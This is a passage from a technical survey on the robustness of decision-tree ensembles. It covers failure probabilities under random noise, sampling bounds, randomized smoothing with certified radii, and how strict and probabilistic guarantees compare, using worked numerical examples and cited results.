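The exception is a ball that only touches the edge of a cell. For example, the closed ball around (5, 5) with ε = 0.5 touches a cell's edge at a = 4.5. Strict robustness fails for this ball when δ = 2, but uniform noise gives exactly a = 4.5 with probability 0, so the probabilistic condition holds even at η = 0. The exception doesn't arise under the open-ball definition of Einziger and colleagues, because an open ball can't touch a cell without overlapping it.

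The match also requires noise that can reach every part of the ball. Normally distributed noise can reach any input, though distant ones are extremely unlikely. With such noise, η = 0 would require the score to stay within δ of f(x) over the entire input space.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some problems, learning a probabilistically robust model takes no more training examples than ordinary learning for any η > 0, however small, while worst-case robustness (η = 0) can require arbitrarily many. We can't tell from this result whether a particular dataset poses such a problem.

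### Why the nearest counterexample is not enough

Two inputs can have the same minimal perturbation and different failure probabilities. In the three-tree example, (6.1, 6.3) and (6.1, 10) both have a positive label, and for both the nearest negative label is 0.5 away. Suppose independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects each feature. At (6.1, 10), the label flips in practice only if a falls to 5.6 or below, which has probability 0.16. At (6.1, 6.3), a fall of 0.5 in b also flips it, so the probability is

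1 − 0.84² ≈ 0.29.

Scher and Trügler derive exact formulas for a classifier with the same kind of right-angled boundary. Far from the corner, the distance to the boundary and the probability of failure indicate similar robustness, but near the corner the distance depends only on the closer of the two sides.

They also compared the two measures on a random forest of 10 trees that distinguishes two species of iris. The measures ranked some test flowers differently, and how closely they agreed depended on the assumed size of the noise. Distance therefore doesn't reliably show which predictions random noise is most likely to change.

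### Three places where probability can enter

Consider the claim that at 90 per cent of test inputs, at most 2 per cent of perturbations change the label, with 95 per cent confidence. It contains three separate percentages:

| What is random | Quantity | In the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation of one input | permitted failure probability η | 2 per cent |
| Which input one tests | robust share ρ | 90 per cent |
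| The sample behind an estimate | confidence | 95 per cent |

The five inputs used earlier to illustrate the robust share show how the first two interact when ε = 0.4 and δ = 2. Under the strict definition, the score is robust at every input except (5.3, 5). Under uniform noise, a exceeds 5.6 there with probability 0.125, so setting η = 0.15 raises the robust share from 80 to 100 per cent. The label is strictly robust at every input except (7, 6), where it flips with probability 0.25, so its robust share stays at 80 per cent for η = 0.15.

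Confidence describes the measurement rather than the model. Computing the failure probability exactly involves no sampling error, so there is no confidence level to report. The error and confidence settings that Naik and colleagues use for XCount also describe the quality of an estimate.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to combining these probabilities, arguing that the permitted failure probability needs its own justification and that adding a confidence level makes the result even harder to interpret. Their alternative, "tower robustness", uses hypothesis testing. It is named after the tower law, which states that the average of the failure probabilities at individual inputs equals the overall probability of failure for a random input with a random perturbation.

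A single overall probability is easier to read, but it can hide how failures are spread across inputs. An overall failure probability of 1 per cent could mean that every input fails 1 per cent of the time, or that one input in a hundred always fails. The difference matters to a customer whose input always fails. Mu and Lim developed their measure for neural networks, but a test that needs only the model's outputs works equally well for trees.

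Symbols vary here too. Mu and Lim use κ for the permitted failure probability, while *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses ρ. Scher and Trügler use γ for the output tolerance.

### Adding up the cells

Because the score is constant in each cell, the failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of the cells where the score is outside the tolerance. If noise affects each feature independently, the probability of a cell is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, as in the table for (5, 5).

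A check doesn't always have to visit every cell, because the splitting method that silva and VoTE use for strict checks can also add up probabilities. In the earlier example at (5, 5) with ε = 1 and δ = 5, the first cut gives a piece with a ≤ 5.6, which passes and has probability 0.8. The failure probability is therefore at most 0.2, and the check can stop if η is 0.2 or more. Otherwise, the second cut, at b = 5.8, splits the rest into a part with probability 0.18 that passes and a part with probability 0.02 that fails. The failure probability is then exactly 0.02, found with two cuts instead of by listing all six cells. BoxQTE narrows its bounds in a similar way, but it bounds a share of the whole input space.

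### The mean is easy to compute, the failure probability is not

The mean score under noise follows from each tree separately, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. At (5, 5) with uniform noise and ε = 1, the means are:

- Tree 1: 10 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.2 = 10.8.
- Tree 2: 8 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.75 = 5.75.
- Tree 3: 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.2.

They add up to 18.75, so the score rises by 1.75 on average. The score never falls below 17 in this ball, so 1.75 is also the mean size of the change. In general, rises and falls can cancel, so a mean change of 0 is weak evidence of robustness.

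The failure probability depends on which trees jump together. Suppose the three trees tested three unrelated features but jumped with the same probabilities as before: Tree 1 by 4 with probability 0.2, Tree 2 by 3 with probability 0.25, and Tree 3 by 2 with probability 0.1. The mean change would still be 1.75. But Trees 1 and 2 could now jump together, and the probability of a change above 5 would rise from 0.02 to 0.065.

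Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study the closely related problem of computing the probability that the label stays the same when some yes-or-no features keep their values and the others take random values. This takes polynomial time for a single tree but is #P-complete for an ensemble, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

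The ensembles that Kantchelian and colleagues build from 3-SAT problems show why the difficulty carries over to noise in a ball. At the input where every feature is 0.5, the border between false and true, uniform noise makes each variable true with probability one half. The probability of a positive score is then the fraction of assignments that solve the problem, so computing it exactly would amount to counting the solutions, while a strict check only has to determine whether there is at least one.

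Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem stays #P-complete even if no tree exceeds a constant size. If the number of trees is fixed instead, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of leaf combinations grows only polynomially. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to analyse than many shallow ones.

Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, studied how much a regressor's output changes when noise affects the most important features. They found no efficient exact method for the mean size of the change, but found one for the mean squared change. Expanding the square gives a sum over pairs of leaves, so one only needs the probability that an input reaches both leaves of a pair. If noise affects each feature independently, this probability is again a product of one-dimensional probabilities.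 The computation takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

The mean squared change also gives a guaranteed limit on the failure probability. By Markov's inequality,

P(|f(x′) − f(x)| > δ) ≤ (mean squared change)/δ².

At (5, 5) with ε = 1, the mean squared change is 6.47, so for δ = 5 the failure probability is at most 0.26. This bound is correct but 13 times the true value of 0.02, so it can certify only large values of η.

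### An exact method in practice

Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, compute the probability that the label stays the same. They divide the input space into a grid of boxes using all the model's thresholds, and run the model at the centre of each box to find its label. They then add up the probabilities of the boxes with the same label as the input. They point out that averaging a robustness computed for each tree would not work, because different trees may fail in different parts of the space.

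Their method covers normal noise, with or without correlation between features. It also covers noise produced by transforming each of several correlated normal variables separately. For such noise, the method converts the thresholds so that the remaining calculation uses only normal noise. For instance, uniform noise around (5, 5) with ε = 1 keeps b at or below 5.8 with probability 0.9. A standard normal variable stays below 1.28 with the same probability, so the threshold 5.8 becomes 1.28. More complicated noise needs numerical integration, which gave unstable results in their first trials, especially for inputs in large boxes.

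The first test used a single tree of depth 4 and 15 iris flowers, with normal noise of variance 0.1 added to each of the four measurements. The probability of keeping the label ranged from 0.567 to 0.99986. Because normal noise is unbounded, every one of these flowers has some chance of getting a different label, and a yes-or-no answer would not show how much that chance varies.

The calculation was much harder even for a small forest. The experiment used 5 trees of depth 3, trained on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. For ten test images, the calculation used between 5,736 and 48,128 boxes per image and took between 153 and 927 seconds. The image with the most boxes also took the longest.

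A faster version of the calculation keeps only the boxes that overlap a box-shaped region around the ellipsoid containing 99 per cent of the noise. This can change the result by at most 1 percentage point. For the slowest image, it left 380 boxes and cut the time to 10 seconds. On the iris data, for which the paper gives both sets of results, the values differed only in the fifth decimal place.

The region could be much smaller. With 25 independent pixels, it extends about 6.7 standard deviations in each direction, and noise falls outside it less than once in a billion draws. Limiting each pixel to about 3.5 standard deviations would still include 99 per cent of noise draws and would probably reduce the number of boxes.

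The grid also uses more boxes than necessary. Five trees of depth 3 have at most 8 leaves each, so there are at most 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations of leaves. Yet the grid, which is finer than the cells, needed 48,128 boxes for a single label. Each box took about 19 milliseconds, which is slow for a product of 25 one-dimensional probabilities. The 927 seconds therefore reflect this implementation more than the limits of exact methods. Still, because the problem is #P-complete, no exact method can be fast for every large ensemble unless counting problems of this kind turn out to be easy.

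### Estimating the failure probability by sampling

Sampling avoids cells altogether. One draws perturbed inputs from D, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction that fail. Hoeffding's bound limits the error of this estimate. If p is the true failure probability and p̂ is the fraction of n independent draws that fail, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for n gives

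n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2t²).

For an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, t = 0.01 and α = 0.05, so n must be at least 18,445. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent takes about 38,000 draws, roughly twice as many. Reducing the error to 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.8 million draws, a hundred times the first figure.

The bound holds for any p, so it is conservative when failures are rare. At p = 0.02, the estimate from 18,445 draws has a standard error of about 0.001, so it will usually be within 0.002 of p.

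The calculation is simpler when a sample contains no failures. If each draw fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.02, this first falls below 5 per cent at n = 149, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049, so 149 draws have at least a 95 per cent chance of including a failure. Conversely, if 149 draws produce no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.02. In general, n draws without a failure give an upper limit on p of about 3/n at the same confidence level, so showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws.

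Requiring a sample with no failures can reject good inputs. Certifying η = 0.05 this way takes 59 draws without a failure. At (5, 5), where the true failure probability is 0.02, a sample of 59 contains at least one failure about 70 per cent of the time. It is better to draw a larger sample and allow some failures. With 8,198 draws, the error is below 0.015 with 95 per cent confidence, so the estimate at (5, 5) should be at most 0.035, which is low enough to certify η = 0.05.

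Testing many inputs requires more confidence in each estimate. With 95 per cent confidence per input, an average of up to 10 out of 200 estimates could fall outside their stated error. Dividing α by 200 gives 95 per cent confidence in all 200 at once, but raises the number of draws per input from 18,445 to 44,936.

Scher and Trügler used 10,000 draws per input, which by Hoeffding's bound keeps the error below 0.014 with 95 per cent confidence. They gave no such bound, but repeated the whole procedure 20 times and found correlations above 0.999 between the runs.

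They also say that sampling suits only inputs with few features. This seems too pessimistic for estimating a failure probability, because Hoeffding's bound doesn't depend on the number of features. Schweimer and Scher compared their method with a million random draws on single trees with 9 to 100 features, and the results differed only from the third decimal place. They suggest that a difference would appear with more features, but the bound gives no reason to expect one. Having many features does make it harder to describe the noise realistically and to find very rare failures.

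Sampling also competes well with exact methods on speed. Gajewski and colleagues gave random sampling about the same running time as their exact calculation of the mean squared change. The average sampling error was between 6 and 16 per cent for single trees, but only 1 to 2 per cent for models with up to 40 trees, because the exact method's running time grows with the square of the model's size, which gave sampling time to draw more points. Using points spread more evenly than random draws reduced the error for the larger models to 0.4 per cent or less, but such points are not independent, so Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply to them.

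### Choosing the noise

A failure probability is only as accurate as the assumed noise distribution. At (5, 5), replacing uniform noise with independent normal noise of the same standard deviation, 0.58, lowers the probability of a label flip from 0.02 to 0.012. Roughly halving the standard deviation, to 0.3, lowers it more than a hundredfold, to about 0.00009. A small error in the assumed noise level can therefore matter more than sampling error.

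Correlation between features can matter just as much. Keep both features uniform between 4 and 6, but let them move together:

| How a and b move | Probability that the label flips |
|---|---|
| Always by the same amount in opposite directions | 0 |
| Independently | 0.02 |
| Rank correlation of 0.5, with normal dependence | about 0.05 |
| Always by the same amount in the same direction | 0.1 |

The label flips only if a rises by more than 0.6 and b by more than 0.8. Two sensors in the same warm room may well drift upwards together, which makes this combination more likely. Whatever the dependence between the two readings, the probability of a flip is at most 0.1, because a flip requires b to exceed 5.8, which has probability 0.1.

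The mean change is 1.75 in all four cases, because each tree tests only one feature. It therefore gives no warning of the difference.

Scher and Trügler used real data to compare independent noise with randomly correlated noise of the same total variance. Correlation noticeably changed the results for the iris forest but hardly affected those for a neural network trained on radar data. There seems to be no way to know in advance whether correlation will matter for a given model, so it is worth running the calculation with more than one plausible correlation.

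The choice of noise distribution can make a prediction look more robust than it is. Schweimer and Scher gave the four iris measurements four different noise distributions, two of which could only raise a value. Several flowers then kept their predicted label with probability exactly 1. If a measurement is above the model's highest threshold for that feature, noise that can only raise it cannot move it across a threshold. A probability of 1 is correct for that noise, but if a real instrument can also read too low, the true probability may be lower.

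Noise can also differ between inputs. A temperature sensor may be less accurate in the heat, and noise can't push a percentage above 100. For categorical features, Scher and Trügler suggest a table with the probability that each category turns into each of the others, which avoids defining a distance between categories.

Their most realistic example takes the noise from data. They trained a neural network to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would fall below 10 kilometres, using ten weather variables from a global reconstruction of past weather. The reconstruction includes ten alternative versions of the weather at each time, and their spread shows how uncertain each variable is and how the errors are related. The failure probability was close to 0 for most predictions and never exceeded one half. The same approach would work for a tree ensemble, since it needs only the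 model's predictions and a source of realistic perturbations.

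## Strict guarantees from random noise

A low failure probability under random perturbations is little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose them at random. Randomized smoothing nevertheless turns such a probability into a strict guarantee by replacing the classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the label the original would give most often if random noise were added to the input. A small shift of the input hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the most common label tends to stay the same.

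Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far the input can move before the winner may change. They add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. If the winning label at x has probability p, and p exceeds one half, then the smoothed classifier returns the same label at every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

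R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so a label that wins 90 per cent of the time is safe up to 1.28σ.

### Why the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)

The proof looks for the worst classifier that is consistent with p.

1. Let S be the set of inputs to which the original classifier gives the winning label. Noise around x lands in S with probability p. If x moves by a distance r, the noise moves with it and may land in S less often.
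2. The move makes points further ahead in its direction more likely than before, and points further behind less likely. The set that loses the most probability therefore consists of everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Any other set with the same p swaps some points behind the boundary for points ahead of it, and so loses less.
3. Measured from x along the direction of the move, the noise has mean 0 before the move, so the boundary has to lie at σΦ⁻¹(p). After the move the mean is r, and the probability of landing in S is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
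4. This is above one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the three-tree example at (5, 5) with σ = 0.5, the label is positive only if a exceeds 5.6 (probability 0.115) and b exceeds 5.8 (probability 0.055). The negative label therefore has probability p = 0.9937. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9937) is about 2.49, the certified radius is 1.25.

Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone can't justify a radius larger than R. A single tree with one test shows why, because its boundary is flat. If the label depends only on whether a exceeds 5.6, then p at (5, 5) is Φ(1.2) and R is 0.6, exactly the distance to the threshold. In the three-tree example, the positive region is a corner, which noise is less likely to land in, and the smoothed label actually stays the same up to a distance of about 1.38.

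### The guarantee covers only the smoothed model

The original three-tree classifier isn't robust at (5, 5) for a straight-line radius of 1.25, because it labels the point (5.7, 5.9), only 1.14 away, as positive. The smoothed classifier labels that point as negative, because noise around it produces a positive label only 34 per cent of the time. Anyone who certifies the smoothed model and then deploys the original has no guarantee. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, likewise describes the smoothed classifier as what the procedure certifies.

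More noise often gives a larger radius, but it can also change the predictions. With σ = 2, the radius at (5, 5) grows to 2.24. But the point (6.5, 6.5), which the original model labels positive, now gets a negative label, because the original model labels only 43 per cent of its noisy copies positive, compared with 89 per cent at σ = 0.5.

For most models nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 random draws to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on p with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the limit is above one half, they put it into the formula for R, and otherwise the procedure abstains. Each certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

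Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 draws agree, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million draws raise the cap to only 4.3σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes better confidence intervals and a new radius based on Lipschitz continuity, but an estimate of p still comes with a confidence level.

### Exact smoothing for one-split trees

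*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) removes the sampling for ensembles of stumps. The score of such an ensemble is a sum of one contribution per feature, and each contribution has finitely many possible values. If the noise is independent across features, the contributions are independent too.

The three-tree example has two contributions. At (5, 5) with σ = 0.5, feature a contributes 15 with probability 0.726, 18 with probability 0.159 and 19 with probability 0.115. Feature b contributes 2 with probability 0.945 and 4 with probability 0.055. The method keeps a table of possible totals and their probabilities, and updates it one feature at a time:

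| Stage | Totals and probabilities |
|---|---|
| Start | 0: 1 |
| After a | 15: 0.726, 18: 0.159, 19: 0.115 |
| After b | 17: 0.686, 19: 0.040, 20: 0.150, 21: 0.109, 22: 0.009, 23: 0.006 |

To add a feature, the method combines each total in the table with each value of the new contribution and multiplies their probabilities. After the last feature, it adds up the probabilities of all totals above the threshold. Only the total 23 exceeds the threshold of 22, so p and R are the same as before.

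This saves work when different combinations reach the same total. With two features it is no quicker than listing the six cells. Suppose a third feature adds 0 or 2 with equal probability. Then 17 + 2 and 19 + 0 both make 19, so the table needs only one entry for them, with probability 0.363. In all, the twelve combinations give eight totals.

Different combinations of leaf values rarely have the same sum if the values are arbitrary decimals, so Horváth and colleagues round them to multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 1. The label depends on whether the average exceeds 0.5. The sum of 500 stumps then has at most 50,001 possible values, whereas 500 features with two values each have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Certifying about 2,000 images with an ensemble of more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds.

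The certificate is exact for the rounded model, which is the one to deploy. Rounding to the nearest step changes the average score by at most 0.005. In tests on handwritten 1s and 5s with uniform noise, accuracy was 97.0 per cent with 50 steps and 94.9 per cent with 10,000, so using 50 steps did no harm and may have helped. With 10 steps, accuracy fell to 72.6 per cent.

Horváth and colleagues also applied sampling to the same ensembles. These are the percentages of 1s and 5s that each method certified with the correct label, for σ = 0.5:

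| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 draws | 92.5 | 85.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 draws | 93.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | 93.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 40.5 |

At small radii, 100,000 draws are nearly as good as the exact calculation. Sampling cannot certify any radius beyond 1.9 because of the 3.8σ cap.

### Other distances and categorical features

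The calculation works for any noise that is independent across features and has a known distribution in each. The choice of noise determines which distance the guarantee uses. Uniform noise of up to λ in each direction gives a guarantee for the sum of the changes, with radius

R = 2λ(p − 1/2).

This holds because the noise fills a box with sides of length 2λ. Moving the box by distances along its axes that add up to r shifts at most a fraction r/(2λ) of it outside its original position, so p falls by at most r/(2λ). At (5, 5) with λ = 1, p is 0.98 and R is 0.96. Raising λ to 2 lowers p to 0.895 but raises R to 1.58.

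Dividing a straight-line radius by the square root of the number of features converts it to a radius for the largest-coordinate distance. For a 784-pixel image, a radius of 0.8 becomes 0.029, or about 7 brightness levels out of 256. Smoothing is less useful for this distance because exact checks of unsmoothed stump ensembles are already fast.

Categorical features get no noise. For each one, the method finds the category that would push the score furthest towards the wrong label. If an attacker may change k categorical features, the method adds up the k largest pushes and shifts the distribution of totals by that amount. Suppose the three-tree example also had a payment method, and switching from cash to card added 1 to the score. A total of 22 would then be enough for a positive label after the switch. At (5, 5) this lowers p from 0.9937 to 0.985 and the certified radius from 1.25 to 1.09.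 The guarantee holds even if the payment method switches and the numerical features change within that radius at the same time.

Horváth and colleagues tested such joint guarantees on census data, using eight categorical and six numerical features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Certified accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 77.5 per cent with no perturbation, 68.1 per cent for a numerical radius of half a standard deviation, and 53.9 per cent if one categorical feature could change as well. The last figure is weak, because a model that gives everyone the same label scores 50 per cent on this measure at every radius.

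### Training for noise

A smoothed classifier is accurate only if the original classifier is accurate on noisy inputs. Horváth and colleagues therefore compute the probability that each training point, with noise added, lands on each side of a split, and use these probabilities as fractional counts. For the six training points used earlier to explain robust splitting, with a split at 5.6 and σ = 0.4, the lower leaf receives 2.60 negative and 0.63 positive points, so its value is 0.63/3.23 = 0.19. The upper leaf's value is 0.86. Ordinary training would have set these values to 0 and 1.

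On breast cancer data with σ = 1, stumps trained this way classified every test input correctly after smoothing. Stumps trained without noise classified 26.3 per cent correctly, because under noise they gave almost every input the rarer label.

With uniform noise, training sometimes places thresholds outside the range of real inputs. For example, if pixels run from 0 to 1, λ is 2 and a stump splits at 2, black and white pixels both fall below the threshold until noise is added. A white pixel then exceeds it a quarter of the time, while a black pixel never does. In an ensemble trained with λ = 2 on images of 2s and 6s, every threshold was below −1 or above 1.9. The original ensemble therefore gives all images the same score, and only the smoothed version can distinguish the digits.

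### Certified accuracy

The earlier results for comparison come from Wang and colleagues, who trained unsmoothed stump ensembles to withstand changes in several features at once. Each entry gives accuracy, then certified accuracy (the robust accuracy that a method can prove) at the stated radius, in per cent.

| Dataset | Distance | Radius | Earlier method | Smoothed | Smoothed and boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
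| Breast cancer | sum | 1.0 | 98.5, 64.2 | 100.0, 81.0 | 100.0, 83.9 |
| Diabetes | sum | 0.05 | 72.7, 68.2 | 76.0, 69.5 | 77.9, 72.1 |
| Shoe images | sum | 0.5 | 87.6, 67.8 | 85.8, 83.3 | 87.2, 84.2 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | sum | 1.0 | 95.5, 83.8 | 96.6, 94.1 | 99.3, 98.1 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | sum | 1.0 | 92.3, 66.5 | 96.3, 93.9 | 96.6, 94.1 |
| Breast cancer | straight line | 0.7 | 91.2, 60.6 | 100.0, 75.2 | 100.0, 82.5 |
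| Diabetes | straight line | 0.05 | not reported | 77.3, 68.2 | 79.9, 71.4 |
| Shoe images | straight line | 0.4 | 75.5, 51.5 | 86.8, 81.2 | 91.0, 84.5 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | straight line | 0.8 | 95.6, 63.4 | 95.8, 91.6 | 99.2, 96.3 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | straight line | 0.8 | 86.3, 23.0 | 96.3, 89.6 | 96.3, 89.6 |

The boosted versions concentrate on training points that the current ensemble can't yet certify. Smoothing gave higher certified accuracy in every comparison, with large gains on the images but gains of only a few percentage points on diabetes. On breast cancer, about three quarters of the test inputs appear to share one label, so a model that always returned that label would have a certified accuracy of about 75 per cent at any radius. Results on the small tabular datasets also depend on how one splits the data. Over five splits of the breast cancer data, accuracy with uniform noise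 averaged 95.2 per cent, not 100.

The methods being compared differ in their models and training as well as in how they certify robustness. Wang and colleagues check stumps by dividing the perturbation budget among the features, rounding conservatively. When distance is measured as the sum of the changes, their method and an exact solver differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in the share of inputs they couldn't verify. Loose certificates therefore probably explain little of the gap, at least for that distance. The better results seem to come mostly from smoothing the model and training it for noise.

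### Deeper trees

The exact method requires the trees' contributions to be independent, but deeper trees that share features have dependent contributions. Suppose one tree outputs 1 if a and b are both high, another outputs 1 if a and c are both high, and each feature is independently high with probability 1/2. Each tree outputs 1 with probability 1/4. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/16 for both trees outputting 1, but the true probability is 1/8 because both trees depend on a.

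Horváth and colleagues extend the method to ensembles of deeper trees in which no feature appears in more than one tree. Each tree takes the place of a single feature's contribution, and the probability of each leaf is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. (Their printed formula for normal noise has Φ⁻¹ where it should have Φ.) Ordinary ensembles reuse their important features in many trees, so few would meet this condition.

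They think the limitation matters little in practice because Wang and colleagues found deeper ensembles more sensitive to perturbations. I think they dismiss it too quickly. In one set of Wang and colleagues' tests, on models trained for the largest-coordinate distance, 20 deeper trees had a lower verified error than 20 stumps on four of five datasets, apparently at the same bounds. Stumps also can't represent a rule such as "positive if exactly one of a and b is high".

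No exact method for finding the most probable label of general deeper ensembles seems to have appeared since. Sampling still works, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any classifier. The theorem also holds with any lower bound on p, so one could split the input space into boxes and stop early. In the three-tree example, knowing only that every input with a ≤ 5.6 is negative gives p ≥ 0.885 and a guaranteed radius of 0.6.

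### Smoothing a regressor

For a regressor, the smoothed model can return the mean score under noise, m(x). Cohen and colleagues cite a general result that applies when the scores lie between 0 and 1. If the noise is normal, Φ⁻¹(m(x)) changes by at most r/σ when x moves a straight-line distance r.

The three-tree score runs from 17 to 23, so subtracting 17 and dividing by 6 puts it on the required scale of 0 to 1. At (5, 5) with σ = 0.5, the mean score is 18.05, which scales to 0.174, and Φ⁻¹(0.174) is −0.94. A move of 0.25 can change that value by at most 0.5, so the mean score stays between 17.45 and 18.99. The smoothed regressor is therefore (0.25, 0.95)-robust at (5, 5) in straight-line distance. Its mean score also never changes by more than 4.8 times the distance moved, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant, which the original ensemble lacks.

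One can compute the mean score tree by tree from the probabilities of the leaf boxes, even when the trees are deep or share features. Comparing the mean score with a threshold also gives a classifier with a guarantee. For a threshold of 22, its certified radius at (5, 5) is 0.95. This is smaller than the 1.25 for the most probable label, but it can be computed without sampling at any depth.

*Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) smooths the output of full regression trees and forests in a similar way, but to make predictions more accurate rather than to certify them. It reports substantial gains over standard forests with a manageable amount of computation. It leaves boosted models to future work because each boosted tree corrects the errors of earlier trees and seems to need its own two smoothing parameters, whereas a forest needs only two in total.

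## Comparing strict and probabilistic robustness

A strictly robust input is also probabilistically robust, for any η and any noise that stays within ε. The converse does not always hold, because an input is not strictly robust if its ball overlaps even slightly with a cell that breaks the tolerance, but it may still be probabilistically robust. Whether such a cell matters depends mainly on whether anyone is looking for it and how often people use the model.

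### When someone searches for the failure

Strict robustness needs no assumption about which perturbations are likely. A fraudster can choose any perturbation that changes the label, however unlikely it is under random noise. In the three-tree example with ε = 1, uniform noise flips the label at (5, 5) with probability 0.02, but an attacker can flip it every time.

The gap widens quickly with the number of features. Suppose a model fails only if eight features all lie in the top tenth of the ball's range. Uniform noise finds this cell with probability

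0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸.

Random sampling needs about 300 million draws to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the failing leaf at least once. Yet a single tree can express the whole rule with eight tests and nine leaves, and a checker that walks through the tree finds the failing leaf after visiting at most 17 nodes. A complete search of a large ensemble may take far longer, but it finds a small cell as easily as a large one with the same tests. Kumar's solver, for example, quickly found a violation that a fine grid of test points had missed.

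A strict proof is also useful when the noise model is uncertain, for example because sensors age or suppliers change. Its guarantee holds as long as the errors stay within ε. If they sometimes exceed ε, the probability of a flip is still at most the probability that they do. The label at (5, 5) is safe for ε = 0.8, so it can flip only if noise moves some feature by more than 0.8. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.2, the probability of such a move is 0.00013. The true probability of a flip is about 4 in 100 million, because both features have to rise. With 100 features and the same safe radius, the bound would weaken to 0.006.

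### When nobody is searching

Under strict robustness, an input that fails once in 100 million draws counts as non-robust, as does one that fails half the time. Scher and Trügler are concerned with measurement errors, drift and data-processing mistakes, which are not chosen to hit the failing cell. If a sensor takes one reading per second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ means one failure about every three years on average. An engineer might reasonably accept that, especially if removing the cell made the model less accurate on everyday readings.

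In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events. They cite evidence that many of the failures attackers find in neural networks lie in regions of very small volume. Operations research and control engineering have long used requirements that must hold with high probability instead of always.

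Strict robustness also requires a fixed limit on the size of the noise, which real noise may not have. A failure probability is defined over the whole noise distribution, so it needs no cut-off.

### Repeated use

A small failure probability per use can become a large one over the life of a model. If each use fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is

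1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.02 and N = 100, the probability of at least one failure is 87 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent, p has to be about 0.0001 over 100 uses and about 10⁻⁸ over a million. Confirming a p of 10⁻⁸ by sampling takes about 300 million draws without a failure, so for a heavily used model, the probabilistic requirement can be as hard to test by sampling as the strict one.

The calculation assumes independent noise at each use. If a badly mounted sensor has the same error every time, the probability of at least one failure stays at 0.02, but if one use fails, all 100 do. The expected number of failures is two in both cases. If the dependence between uses is unknown, N × p is still an upper limit on the probability of at least one failure, but it is useful only when it is below 1.

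Repeated attempts also help people who know nothing about the model. An applicant who can resubmit a form 100 times with small random changes has the same 87 per cent chance of landing at least once in a region that covers 2 per cent of the ball.

### Small errors everywhere or large errors rarely

Both δ and η relax the requirement that the output never change. When η = 0, any perturbation may change the score by up to δ, whereas when δ = 0, the score may change by any amount, but with probability at most η. A larger δ can allow a smaller η. For example, at (5, 5) with ε = 1 and uniform noise, the three-tree example passes with δ = 6 and η = 0, with δ = 5 and η = 0.02, and with δ = 4 and η = 0.045.

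η does not account for the size of the rare errors. For instance, we could add a fourth tree to the example that outputs 1,000 if a > 5.6 and b > 5.8, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a change above 5 would still be 0.02, so the ensemble would still pass with δ = 5 and η = 0.02, but the worst-case change would grow from 6 to 1,006.

The average change over the worst share η of perturbations does reflect their size. In finance, this average is called the conditional value at risk, and Robey and colleagues use it as their training loss. For η = 0.05 in the original example, the worst 5 per cent consists of 2 per cent with a change of 6, 2.5 per cent with a change of 5 and 0.5 per cent with a change of 4. The average is

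(0.02 × 6 + 0.025 × 5 + 0.005 × 4)/0.05 = 5.3.

With the fourth tree, the average is about 405. The average is never below the smallest δ that meets the probabilistic requirement for the same η, which is 4 here, so the requirement is met whenever the average is at most δ.

A simpler remedy is to set two requirements, for example that the prediction changes by more than 5 with probability at most 0.02 and never changes by more than 10. The original ensemble meets both, but the one with the fourth tree fails the second. A classifier has no δ, so we can relax the requirement only by permitting some failures or reducing ε.

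### What robustness to most perturbations costs in accuracy

Robey and colleagues work out the cost of each notion for a simple problem. There are two classes, and the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The class means are μ and −μ, at a straight-line distance m = ‖μ‖ from the origin. Perturbations are uniform in a straight-line ball whose radius ε is less than m, and the classifiers are linear. The best ordinary classifier then returns the positive label if

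x·μ > q/2,

where q is the logarithm of the ratio of negative to positive cases. The best probabilistically robust linear classifier returns it if

(1 − v/m) x·μ > q/2.

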